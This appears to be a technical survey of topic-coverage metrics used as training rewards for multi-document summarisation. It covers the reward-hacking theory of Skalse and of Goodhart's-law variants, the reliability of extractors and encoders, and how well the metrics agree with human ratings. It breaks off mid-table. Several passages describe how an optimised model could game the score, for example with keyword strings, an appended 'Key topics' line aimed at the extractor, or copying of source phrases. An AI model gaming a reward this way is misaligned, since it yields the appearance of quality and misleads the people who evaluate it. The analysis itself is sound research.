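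Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how easily a reasonable simplification can go wrong. Suppose a proxy counts each clean room as 1. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is unsafe, because it favours cleaning the attic and bedroom over cleaning the kitchen alone, which is worth more. Topic coverage makes the same simplification when it gives every source topic equal weight. This does no harm when the topics matter about equally, but when an article has one major event and several minor ones, the score can favour a text that covers only the minor events over one that covers only the major event.

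Their main theorem suggests that a better topic score could not escape the problem completely. It concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, roughly some policy together with every small adjustment to its probabilities. On such a set, two non-constant reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. Looking only at policies that do well on the proxy, or only at nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, since those sets contain open sets too.

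Average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions do not point in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other.

The theorem applies when there are finitely many situations and actions, and the reward depends only on the current ones. Text generation with a maximum length meets these conditions if the situation includes the sources and everything written so far, and the score is given with the last token. The result may not apply to an actual network, which has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without an open subset, and only some of them allow unhackable pairs.

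The definition is also very demanding, and Skalse and colleagues describe it as "arguably too strict". Suppose three summaries have true qualities of 0, 4 and 10 and topic scores of 0.50, 0.59 and 0.60, so that the score ranks them perfectly. A model that writes the worst and the best equally often has an average quality of 5 and an average score of 0.55. A model that always writes the middle summary has a lower quality (4) but a higher score (0.59). The definition therefore counts the score and the true quality as a hackable pair, though few people would call this gaming.

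For a finite set of policies, they prove that there is always a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof assumed without stating: the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. If they do, any two non-constant rewards rank the policies either identically or in reverse. The theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, so topic F1 may still be hackable even in best-of-n, which picks from a handful of finished texts.

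Laidlaw and colleagues give a looser definition that is closer to what practitioners worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. Whether topic F1 is hackable in this sense depends on which outputs the optimiser reaches, because excellent summaries and strings of keywords can tie for the highest score.

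### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Topic scores are vulnerable to all four.

Best-of-n selection among ordinary summaries is subject to regressional failure. Part of the winner's lead comes from better content and part from luck, such as the extractor phrasing a topic just as it did for the source. In the simplest model, the score is quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the winner's lead over the average is noise. Selection still improves quality, but by less than the gain in score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind of failure to overcome,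 since Bayes' rule can correct for the expected shortfall.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or how common large discrepancies are, with longer tails making harm more likely. A keyword string with an F1 of 0.93 is one such large discrepancy, and how often a model produces one has to be measured.

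That string also illustrates extremal failure, where optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Every system that Li and colleagues test has an average topic F1 between about 0.48 and 0.61. Within that range, a higher score may well mean that a summary picks out the right subjects, but those results are not evidence of what a score of 0.93 means. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

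Suppose that a writer who understands three articles tends to name their main subjects and explain them well. Understanding then causes both topic coverage and quality. Directly inserting the topic phrases raises the score without improving the writer's understanding. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form of causal failure metric manipulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives a parallel example in which informative answers tend to be long, and a reward model that has learned to use length as a sign of quality ends up selecting answers that are longer but no better.

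Adversarial failure requires another agent that acts on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly apocryphal example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In their model, the agent finds a previously constant cause of the metric and changes it. For the topic score, an obvious candidate is whether the summary ends with a line such as "Key topics: flood damage, evacuation order, relief funding". The extractor is a language model that reads the summary, so this line could influence which topics it extracts, but there is no reason to add it until someone rewards the score. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, but expected that later systems might be capable of them.

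### Whether an optimiser gets there

These arguments show that high-scoring bad texts exist, but not that training or selection will find them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They trained policies in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation continued.

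Their explanation is geometric. Optimising a proxy that points less than 90° away from the true reward at first raises both. Once the policy reaches the boundary of what is possible, it has to move along that boundary, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. This drop is rarer when the angle is smaller and the optimisation weaker. Given an upper bound on the angle, they can stop in time to avoid any drop, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Using the method on topic F1 would require a bound on the angle between topic F1 and true quality, which the formulas do not provide.

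GRPO can reinforce only what the model has written, and a model that writes ordinary prose will almost never produce "flood damage" three times and stop. It will much more often replace a paraphrase with the source's own phrase, and each replacement raises the score a little. Training therefore seems more likely to lead to gradual copying of key phrases than to bare repetition. Two of Li's team read 200 summaries from their trained models and found no excessive repetition of topic words, but they do not report checking for this kind of copying.

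## How far the score depends on the topic extractor and the sentence encoder

Topic F1 uses a topic extractor to choose the phrases it compares and a sentence encoder to measure the distances between them. Changing either one can change the same summary's score. Direct tests of the extractor exist but are small. Most encoder tests use whole sentences, so their results apply only partly to topic phrases.

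### Two extractors rated by people

Li and colleagues compared topic lists from Qwen2.5-7B, their main extractor, with lists from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model from the same family. Two graduate-level annotators read ten documents chosen at random from the Multi-XScience training set. They rated both lists for each document from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which model had produced which list.

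| Criterion | Question for the annotators | 7B | 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the phrases reflect the central themes? | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Coverage | Do they represent the varied, important parts of the document? | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Specificity | Are they precise rather than vague? | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Redundancy | Do any repeat or overlap? (5 is best) | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The lists for three of the documents show where the small model lost points:

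| 0.5B topics | 7B topics |
|---|---|
| Effective, problem solving, resource bounded, communication, collaborative | Communication strategies, collaborative problem solving, resource limitations, task requirements, experimental simulations |
| Parsimonious, task-oriented, information, recovery, dialogue | Principle of Parsimony, Task-Oriented Dialogue, Recovery Strategies, Information Transfer, HCRC Map Task |
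| Contextual, text, topic, retrieval, display | Natural Language Processing, TextTiling, TileBars, Cougar, Topic Labeling |

The small model tends to break technical terms into single words. "Parsimonious" and "recovery" come from the second document, but they could describe many others. For another document, the model returned only four phrases, including "low frequency".

The 7B model is clearly the better extractor, but because it has a perfect average on every criterion, the ratings cannot be used to distinguish its good lists from its excellent ones. Li and colleagues also do not report how well the two annotators agreed. The annotators rated topics from published abstracts, whereas during training the extractor also has to read summaries written by a 0.5B model, which may be repetitive or badly organised.

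Trainin and Abend (2025) argue in *T5Score* that most existing ways of evaluating topics were not designed for lists written by language models, and that annotators who use them often disagree. Their method, which is for topic sets that describe several documents, splits the quality of a set into separate aspects and measures each with an easy annotation task that people or a model can do. They report strong agreement between annotators. Questions like the coverage question above are harder to answer consistently because the annotator has to decide what matters in the document and judge five phrases against it at the same time.

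### Poor topics, nearly the same training result

Li and colleagues also trained the same summariser with each extractor supplying the topics for its reward. They measured the results with the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L against the gold summaries:

| Dataset | Before training | Trained with 0.5B topics | Trained with 7B topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News | 14.31 | 19.82 | 20.20 |
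| Multi-XScience | 11.19 | 13.09 | 13.86 |

The weak extractor achieved 94% of the improvement on Multi-News and 71% on Multi-XScience. On Multi-News, the remaining difference of 0.38 is too small to interpret, because a separate experiment with the topic F1 reward had a standard deviation of 0.59 over three random seeds, around a mean ROUGE of 20.88. On Multi-XScience, the difference of 0.77 is well above the corresponding standard deviation of 0.17, so better topics seem to have helped on that dataset, which is also where the rated documents came from.

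The reward may still work when the extracted topics are poor, for three reasons. The same extractor is applied to the source and the summary, so if it reduces "Recovery Strategies" to "recovery" in both, the two lists still match. GRPO compares summaries only with others of the same input, so a source topic that is equally far from all eight summaries has no effect on their ranking. Finally, random errors should largely cancel out over the roughly 45,000 training inputs in Multi-News.

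Alternatively, much of the improvement may have little to do with topics. Every reinforcement-learning run also included a reward for keeping to a target length, and in early trials without effective length control, some summaries grew to five times the target. Padding lowers a summary's ROUGE precision, so shorter output could raise the score even if the choice of content stayed the same.

One comparison suggests that length is not the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues combined the same length reward with a model of human preferences instead of topic F1, mean ROUGE reached only 15.58 on Multi-News and fell to 10.25 on Multi-XScience. This is not a clean test, because the preference model may itself have made the summaries worse. Li and colleagues don't report a run with the length reward alone, which would show how much length contributes, or a run that scored each summary against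 topics from unrelated articles, which would show whether the topics need to be right at all.

On present evidence, the topic reward probably contributes something, but its contribution may be crude. A list such as "information, recovery, dialogue" is enough to distinguish a summary about dialogue systems from one that is off topic, but not to check whether the summary covers each paper's particular findings.

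### How many topics are enough

Before any training, Li and colleagues tested whether adding topics to the prompt helps models write Multi-News summaries. They put 1, 5 or 10 topic phrases after each source article and compared the resulting summaries with those from a prompt without topics. The 7B model supplied the phrases, and models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters wrote the summaries.

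A single topic made the summaries worse at all three model sizes, which Li and colleagues attribute to the topic constraining the summary too much. Five or ten topics clearly helped the two smaller models. The 7B model, which had a mean ROUGE of 19.9 without topics, gained nothing from its own topic phrases. That makes sense if the list contains only what the model could already find in the article.

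The experiment shows that a short list of good phrases can usefully guide content, at least for a weak model, but it doesn't test the list as a measure. A phrase may help a model write about the evacuation and still be a poor basis for judging how well it did so. Because there was no gain at 7B, it is also uncertain whether the 0.5B summariser's improvements would carry over to a stronger one.

### Whether an extractor returns the same topics twice

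Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so an extractor can return different phrases when it reads the same text again. In the earlier flood example, topic F1 is 0.595 if the extractor lists the mayor's speech among the summary's topics and 0.660 if it doesn't, so the score of an unchanged summary can move by 0.065 between runs. Training raised average topic F1 on Multi-News by less than that, from 0.562 to 0.600.

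This has little effect on averages over thousands of summaries, because the random part mostly cancels, but it can affect a single summary's score or a choice between eight candidates. Li and colleagues extract the source topics once and reuse them, which keeps the comparison fair across summaries but also carries any mistake in that extraction into every comparison.

They do not report how often repeated extractions agree. The closest evidence comes from models that extract other things:

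- *Claims.* *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracts claims from a model's written reasoning, three times from the same text. It measures agreement with the Jaccard overlap, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. The average was 0.89 in one case and 0.79 in another. For two lists of 25 claims, 0.79 means that about 22 appear in both.
- *Answers about a paper.* In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered 44 questions about the same paper eight times. The average cosine similarity between answers to the same question was 0.664. It was 0.921 for factual questions, such as the publication reference, and 0.750 for descriptive ones, and open-ended questions varied more.
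- *Points from an interview.* *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) processed one transcript ten times at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. A limitation mentioned in the interview appeared in seven of the ten results. Low temperatures gave more consistent output but sometimes missed nuances.

Asking for an article's five main topics is a fairly open-ended question. The most prominent topics will probably recur each time the question is asked, but the fourth and fifth are likely to change more. Since all topics carry equal weight, an unstable fifth topic affects the score as much as a stable first one.

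Some of the variation is only in wording, which an encoder should ignore. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), which has models write out knowledge from memory rather than from a document, shows how much the measured agreement depends on the matching method. When it varied the seed, the resulting lists of named entities had an exact overlap of only 0.33, but 57.9% of the items had a match in meaning, and the cosine-based similarity was 0.89. The cosine-based score makes the lists look nearly identical, even though about two in five items had no match in meaning.

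### Prompts, models and long inputs

The wording of the prompt also affects which phrases the model extracts. *ConExion* (2025) tested this with Llama 3 70B on two standard collections of texts with known keyphrases. Adding context to the instructions or including examples improved the results. Examples similar to the text gave the highest precision, but only by a small margin over examples chosen in other ways. Li and colleagues use a single prompt with no examples, so their extractor may have room for improvement.

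Agreement between prompts is evidence that an extractor is stable but only weak evidence that it is accurate, so it should not be the only reason for choosing a prompt. An extractor that returned "news, events, people" for every text would be perfectly stable but useless. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), a study of hospital discharge summaries, points out that two prompts can agree on a wrong category, and can disagree where the text allows two readings.

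A larger model does not guarantee stable output either. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) ran open models three times on tasks that extract evidence from papers. Most results varied little between runs, and the variation depended more on the model family than on the type of task. Qwen 3.5-9B was among the most stable models, while the much larger Qwen 3.5-122B fluctuated somewhat more and MiniMax-M2.5 was the least stable. Extracting from each paper separately and then combining the results also affected consistency for some models, perhaps because each extra step adds variation.

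Dalerci and colleagues also found, across 39 models, that size alone was a poor predictor of quality. Some of those models returned malformed lists, with hundreds of topics or whole sentences, which would distort topic F1 too. Several hundred phrases from a summary would give almost every source topic a close match, so coverage would rise, and precision would stay high if most of the phrases came from the sources. A whole sentence treated as one topic can mix several subjects, and its embedding may then lie moderately close to all of them. A program can catch both cases by checking the number and length of the phrases before it computes a score, and rerunning the extractor if they are out of range.

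When the input is long, the extractor may also pick up topics from the beginning and miss those in the rest. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Topic Modeling*, found signs of a related problem with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They asked the models for the topics of whole collections of short texts, supplied up to 1,000 at a time, and measured the share of texts that contained at least one of the resulting topic words. For five topics in a collection of tweets, the best GPT result was 0.241, compared with 0.337 for latent Dirichlet allocation, a much older statistical method. Doi and colleagues suspect that the models attended to only part of the input.

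Their measure counts only exact word matches, however, so it favours common words over precise ones and gives no credit for synonyms. The GPT models used some words that were absent from the texts, mostly synonyms and related forms, so lower coverage could come partly from better vocabulary. The test also concerns neglected documents in a collection, not neglected passages within one article. The direct check for neglected passages would be to move a paragraph from the start of an article to the end and see whether its topic disappears from the list.

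### What an encoder notices when the meaning changes

The encoder receives only the phrases that the extractor outputs. Researchers test encoders by editing a text to change its meaning while keeping most of its words, then checking whether the encoder places the original closer to this edited version or to a paraphrase. A good encoder should place it closer to the paraphrase.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent and used a tool to negate one sentence of each pair. For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", one widely used encoder gave a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to the negation.

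In Cao's test, all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder in topic F1, ranked the paraphrase above the negation in 71.45% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This was the lowest result of the ten encoders, and the best reached 83.64%. A harder test offered three candidates and combined negation with antonyms, so that a correct paraphrase might replace "not cheap" with "expensive". On this test all-mpnet-base-v2 was right 31.32% of the time, slightly below the 33.33% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was relying on shared words.

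The embeddings do contain some information about negation. Cao measured how much each dimension helps to favour paraphrases over negations, and gave the more helpful dimensions greater weight in the cosine. With 200 training examples from the harder test, the accuracy of all-mpnet-base-v2 on the remaining examples rose from 32.1% to 45.22%. Weights learned from the simpler test slightly reduced the encoder's correlation with human similarity ratings, from 0.8637 to 0.8548. Cao recommends the original embeddings for tasks such as grouping texts by topic, where a sentence and its negation belong together.

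Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of edits in *Sentence Smith*. (This is a different group from the one behind topic F1.) Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph and generates a new sentence from it. The program keeps the new sentence only if a second model is more than 90% confident that it contradicts the original. Two annotators examined 200 of the edited sentences and found that nearly all had changed in meaning.

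The table shows how often, across 29 encoders, the edited sentence was rated at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase was. The examples in the last column are invented and show a comparable change in a topic phrase.

| Edit | Encoder misled | Comparable change in a topic phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 30.96% | "rising unemployment" to "falling unemployment" |
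| Add a negation | 29.17% | "evacuation order" to "no evacuation order" |
| Swap two roles | 20.84% | "council loan to company" to "company loan to council" |
| Remove a detail | 10.33% | "dam inspection" to "inspection" |
| Use a more general word | 8.69% | "flood damage" to "disaster damage" |

The two studies seem to disagree about all-mpnet-base-v2. *Sentence Smith* describes it as the most robust encoder across the different edits, but ranks it eighth overall, behind sentence-t5-large and six others. Part of the disagreement comes from the test material. On the harder of *Sentence Smith*'s two datasets, all-mpnet-base-v2 and three encoders that outperformed it in Cao's test score between 0.691 and 0.695, so the differences Cao found nearly vanish. Either way, the encoder is far from reliable when a few words reverse the meaning of a sentence.

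### Which of these faults matter for phrases

Neither study tested topic phrases, so the following points are inferences from how the phrases are built. Opposites are the most serious concern, because two short phrases can easily have opposite meanings. "Rising unemployment" and "falling unemployment" are both natural topics, and they share the word "unemployment". If the encoder places them close together, a summary that reverses the trend will keep most of its score.

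Negation matters less at this stage, but only because the extractor has usually removed it. Few lists of key phrases would include "no evacuation order". Role swaps are even rarer, because most topic phrases name a subject without specifying who did what. The test results for these two edits therefore apply mainly to scores that match whole sentences, such as the coverage measure that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez use for research themes.

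Topic phrases can omit details or use general words, so the low failure rates for these changes are mildly reassuring. They suggest that encoders often distinguish a specific term from a vaguer one, which would limit the advantage of broad topics such as "disaster response". But a sentence gives the encoder more context than a two-word phrase, and the filter in *Sentence Smith* removed the subtler edits. The test would have to be repeated with phrases to show whether the result holds for them.

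An encoder that ignores negation can still be suitable for measuring topic coverage. "Evacuation order" and "no evacuation order" should match if the score is only meant to show whether the summary discusses the evacuation. However, that match is not evidence that the summary reports the evacuation correctly.

### Similarity without information

An encoder can also give high similarity scores to text that contains almost no information. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study systems that try to reconstruct speech from brain recordings. To check BERTScore, a common way of scoring these systems, they replaced the system's output with the same words every time and scored those words against the true transcripts. "The the" scored 0.868, "the" scored 0.826 and "I don't know" scored 0.800. A published system that used real brain recordings had scored about 0.84.

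BERTScore matches single words against a reference, while topic F1 matches topic phrases against a source, so these numbers do not transfer directly. An extractor is also unlikely to list "the" as a topic. But both scores average the similarity to the nearest match, so both give some credit to text that matches nothing well. For topic F1, the concern is vague phrases such as "recent developments" or "key findings", which might lie moderately close to many subjects.

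How much credit unrelated text receives depends on the encoder. In Cao's study, most encoders gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8 to sentence pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar, while E5 encoders gave 0.6 to 1. Changing the encoder could raise every topic score even if the summaries stayed the same, so scores from different encoders are not comparable.

A simple control would be to score each summary against the sources of a different input. If these mismatched pairs had an average topic F1 of 0.45, the untrained summariser's 0.562 would be 0.112 above the baseline and the trained one's 0.600 would be 0.150 above it, an improvement of about a third. Measured from zero, the improvement is 7%. Li and colleagues give no such baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a rise of 0.038 is large or small.

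### Letting a language model decide the match

A language model can decide whether two items match, with embeddings used only to select the pairs worth checking. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, do this to measure how many of an expert's criteria for reviewing legal and business documents appear in a large pool of criteria they generated. For each expert criterion, an encoder finds the six nearest candidates in the pool. A language model then decides whether any of them raises the same issue about the same thing and calls for the same action.

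Precision uses a separate search in the other direction. For each candidate, the encoder finds the six nearest expert criteria, and the language model answers a differently worded question about them. Both measures count matches without partial credit.

The shortlist saves many comparisons when the lists are long. The four test tasks have 248 expert criteria and 1,560 candidates in total. Comparing every expert criterion with every candidate for the same task would take 96,246 decisions, while the shortlists need at most 1,488 for recall and 9,360 for precision. However, a true match ranked seventh or lower is lost, because the language model judges only shortlisted pairs.

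For topic F1, a shortlist of six would not reduce the work of computing coverage, since a summary has only five topics. Giving the language model both short topic lists at once would be more practical. That would take one call for each pair of article and summary, or about 15,000 calls for one set of summaries of the whole Multi-News test set, which is feasible for an evaluation.

Training would need far more calls. Eight summaries per input, an average of 2.7 articles and two passes through the training set would require about 1.9 million, in addition to the roughly 720,000 that the extractor already makes. The cosine calculation takes almost no compute by comparison. Li and colleagues found that a preference model took more than 20 seconds per input when it had to read the full articles, which was too slow for training.

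Like a count above a threshold, a yes-or-no decision also gives training less information than a cosine does. If all eight summaries match the same number of topics, the topic reward cannot rank them. This is a loss only if the small differences in cosine reflect something a reader would care about.

The language model's decisions need checking too. Karkehabadi and colleagues use the same model to generate the criteria and judge the matches, and did not have people independently validate its judgements. When comparing topic phrases, such a judge should distinguish "rising" from "falling" better than cosine similarity does. But it too would receive only the phrases, so it could not restore a negation that the extractor had dropped.

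## Whether coverage scores agree with human ratings

Researchers usually validate a metric by checking whether people also rate its high-scoring texts highly. Nobody appears to have done this for topic F1, so the evidence comes from tests of its phrase matching and of similar metrics.

### Agreement on summaries and on systems

At the summary level, researchers correlate the metric's score for each summary with a human rating of the same summary. At the system level, they average the scores and the ratings over each system's summaries, then compare the averages. Summary-level agreement matters more for optimisation, because best-of-n and GRPO compare individual summaries.

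Three correlation coefficients are common, all running from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs of items that have the same order by score and by rating, minus the share that have opposite orders. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.5 means the two orders match for 75% of pairs.

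Correlations for single summaries and for system averages can differ greatly because averaging reduces random error. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, and true quality has a standard deviation of 1 across summaries and 0.5 across system averages. The score's correlation with true quality is then 1 ÷ √(1 + 9) = 0.32 for single summaries. Averaging over 100 summaries per system cuts the noise's standard deviation to 0.3 and raises the correlation to 0.5 ÷ √(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.86.

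*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) found a gap of this size when it compared several metrics with human judgements of completeness, the share of important facts that a summary includes, on 2,500 news summaries from 25 systems. Scores from G-Eval, a method of prompting GPT-4 to rate summaries, had a correlation with the human judgements of 0.314 for individual summaries and 0.908 for systems.

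By contrast, ROUGE-L agreed less with human ratings for systems (0.238) than for individual summaries (0.425). Averaging a system's scores doesn't remove an error that affects all of its summaries, such as low scores for heavy paraphrasing.

### What nobody has measured for topic F1

Li and colleagues do not report how well their topic scores correlate with human ratings of summaries. They explain that multi-document inputs make extensive manual evaluation difficult. Their November 2025 conference poster lists only one human evaluation, which is of topic phrases, and no later study seems to have measured the correlation.

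They used an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, to compare summaries instead. Its preferences matched the topic F1 ranking in seven of the eight comparisons between systems. But they prompted it to choose the summary that was "more topically aligned" with the sources, so the result is evidence that topic F1 measures topical alignment, not that people would find the higher-scoring summary better.

Li and colleagues also give no topic score for the gold summaries, although computing one would need no new annotation because the datasets already contain those summaries. SummaC-Conv, the entailment metric they tried first, sometimes scored gold summaries below largely copied text. Without a topic score for the gold summaries, readers can't tell whether topic F1 has the same fault.

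Gold summaries could score poorly. In Multi-XScience, 57.1% of the words in gold summaries do not appear in the sources, compared with 17.8% in Multi-News, and an encoder only partly makes up for differences in wording. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the gold summaries, and its results are weak evidence for this. On Multi-XScience, it had a higher mean ROUGE than the model trained on topic F1 (17.72 against 13.86) but a lower topic F1 (about 0.495 against 0.557). The fine-tuned model often repeated citation placeholders, which may explain part of the difference in topic F1.

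Human summaries of other texts also differ from machine ones in ways that could lower their topic scores. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found that human summaries had a more varied vocabulary, while models tended to repeat terms from the subject area. Raters in the same study found the human summaries more informative, so a score that rewards the source's own phrases could wrongly rank the machine summaries higher.

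Although the entailment metric, SummaC-Conv, gives higher scores to copied text, its scores had a correlation of 0.828 in Song's tests with human judgements of faithfulness, the quality it is designed to measure.

Entailment models can also measure coverage if researchers design the score for it. *SAUCE* (2026) compares summaries of accurate conversation transcripts with summaries of transcripts that contain speech-recognition and translation errors. Its entailment-based coverage score was highly correlated with transcript quality, while SummaC showed little or no correlation. The test uses transcript quality instead of human ratings, and assumes that a worse transcript leads to a worse summary.

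### People agree with the phrase matching

The phrase-comparison step is the best-supported part of topic F1. *KPEval* (Wu, Yin and Chang, 2023) uses the same formulas for precision, recall and F1 to compare a model's keyphrases with those people assigned to a document. It also uses the same encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, but with further training on about a million keyphrases.

The study used 100 scientific papers and news articles, each with keyphrases from five systems. Three annotators per list rated how similar each phrase was to the closest phrase in the other list, which is what the formulas estimate. This produced 13,401 phrase-level ratings, with good agreement between annotators.

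| Method of comparing phrases | Pearson correlation, scientific papers | Pearson correlation, news |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.705 | 0.768 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.870 | 0.911 |
| The same encoder after further training | 0.898 | 0.926 |

The unmodified encoder therefore does well on ordinary keyphrases. With SpanBERT, however, the formulas had a lower Kendall correlation with the ratings than exact matching did on both collections.

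*Document Topic Alignment Metrics for Evaluating Topic Models* (2026), a smaller study, also found agreement with human ratings. It compares topics with short social-media posts about public health. For 100 pairs of a post and a topic, its basic alignment score had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings.

In both studies, people judged how well topics matched, not how good a text was. The keyphrases in Wu's study came from ordinary systems, so the high correlations also don't show how the encoder handles rare but important pairs such as "rising unemployment" and "falling unemployment".

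### Topic clusters and weighted word fragments

Schaper and colleagues tested a complete topic-based score against human ratings. Their method groups source sentences into topics and divides the summary's words among those topics. They used two multi-document news collections, TAC'08 and TAC'09, which together contain 92 sets of ten articles, with 55 or 57 machine summaries per set. The human rating was the Pyramid score, which measures how much of the important content a summary contains.

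The method's scores had a Pearson correlation with human ratings of 0.404 on TAC'08 and 0.349 on TAC'09. The TAC'09 figure is fairer because Schaper and colleagues chose the method's settings on TAC'08. The best version of PacSum, which has no topic clusters, reached 0.507 and 0.500, and the better version of SUPERT, another embedding metric, reached 0.466 and 0.436.

This is the closest published test to the one that topic F1 needs. It uses multi-document news, source topics and the same encoder. The correlation with human ratings was modest, and simpler metrics did better. But the tested metric's formula differs enough from topic F1's that topic F1 might do better or worse.

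*Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) scores a summary by the short word fragments it shares with the source document, without using topics or embeddings. A fragment has a high weight if it is frequent in the document but rare in the rest of the collection. The score is the total weight of the shared fragments, divided by the total for all fragments in the document and multiplied by a length penalty.

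They compared it with human ratings of relevance, meaning whether a summary contains the source's main ideas. The table gives Spearman correlations:

| Dataset | Systems and documents | Relevance, system level | Relevance, summary level | Summary length, summary level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 23 systems, 100 documents | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| ArXiv (papers) | 12 systems, 18 documents | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
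| GovReport (reports) | 12 systems, 18 documents | 0.71 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The system-level results look strong but are uncertain. With 12 systems, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Gigant and colleagues also considered these correlations when choosing the score's settings.

The agreement is much weaker for single summaries. On SummEval, the score is more closely related to length than to relevance, and the length penalty helps explain why. It halves the score of a summary half as long as its document, but takes only about 0.2% off one a fifth as long. Within the normal range, a longer summary can therefore include more fragments with almost no penalty.

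Gigant and colleagues also tested the effect of poor references. They gradually replaced the human references with three random sentences from the source, or with its first or last three sentences, and measured how well ROUGE-1 ranked the systems. ROUGE-1 was sensitive to the change, but less so when combined with their score. Their own score did not change, since it doesn't use references.

Topic F1 would pass the same test for the same reason, but a metric that is unaffected by bad references can still agree poorly with human ratings.

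### Matching facts instead of topics

Song and colleagues' FineSurE method replaces topic phrases with key facts, short sentences that each state one piece of information. A language model decides which key facts follow from the summary and which summary sentences support them.

Completeness = key facts that follow from the summary ÷ all key facts

Conciseness = summary sentences that support a key fact ÷ all summary sentences

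Completeness and conciseness are the counterparts of topic coverage and topic precision. With GPT-4 and a list of key facts written by people, completeness scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.688 with human judgements of individual summaries, and conciseness scores had one of 0.505. ROUGE-1 had lower correlations, 0.484 for completeness and 0.387 for conciseness.

Using the human-written list of key facts gives FineSurE an advantage, because the annotators judged the summaries against the same list. When GPT-4 wrote the list instead, the correlation for completeness fell to 0.571. That is still higher than for any other metric in the comparison, but the drop shows that agreement with human ratings depends on the list as well as the matching.

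ICAT, which Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, developed for long answers to questions, adds a check of the facts. A question about the health effects of coffee, for example, has several aspects, including benefits and risks. ICAT proceeds as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. A search retrieves passages that might support each claim, from a fixed collection or from the web.
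3. An entailment model removes claims that none of the passages support.
4. A language model matches the remaining claims to the aspects of the question.

Coverage is the share of aspects that at least one verified claim addresses. For each answer, three annotators marked which aspects it covered, and Samarinas and colleagues compared the resulting human coverage scores with ICAT's. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a ready-made list of aspects, the Pearson correlation was 0.422 using the fixed collection and 0.525 using the web. When the model generated the aspects itself, the correlations fell to 0.246 and 0.055 respectively.

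Samarinas and colleagues thought the generated aspects were better than the ready-made ones and suggested that a more complete list would have raised the correlation, but they did not test this. Topic F1 also depends on a machine-made list, although its extractor works from the source rather than inferring aspects from a question. Together with the smaller drop for FineSurE, the result suggests that good matching cannot make up for a list that differs from what people consider important.

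*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write 6 to 12 questions about a document's main content, and measures coverage as the share that the summary can answer. On human-annotated datasets with documents of up to 27,000 words, the best Kendall correlation with human coverage ratings was 0.738.

These scores can all be called "coverage", but they measure different things. Suppose an article reports that the council ordered an evacuation, and the summary states, "No evacuation was ordered."

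| Score | What the summary should cover | What earns credit | Result for the false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
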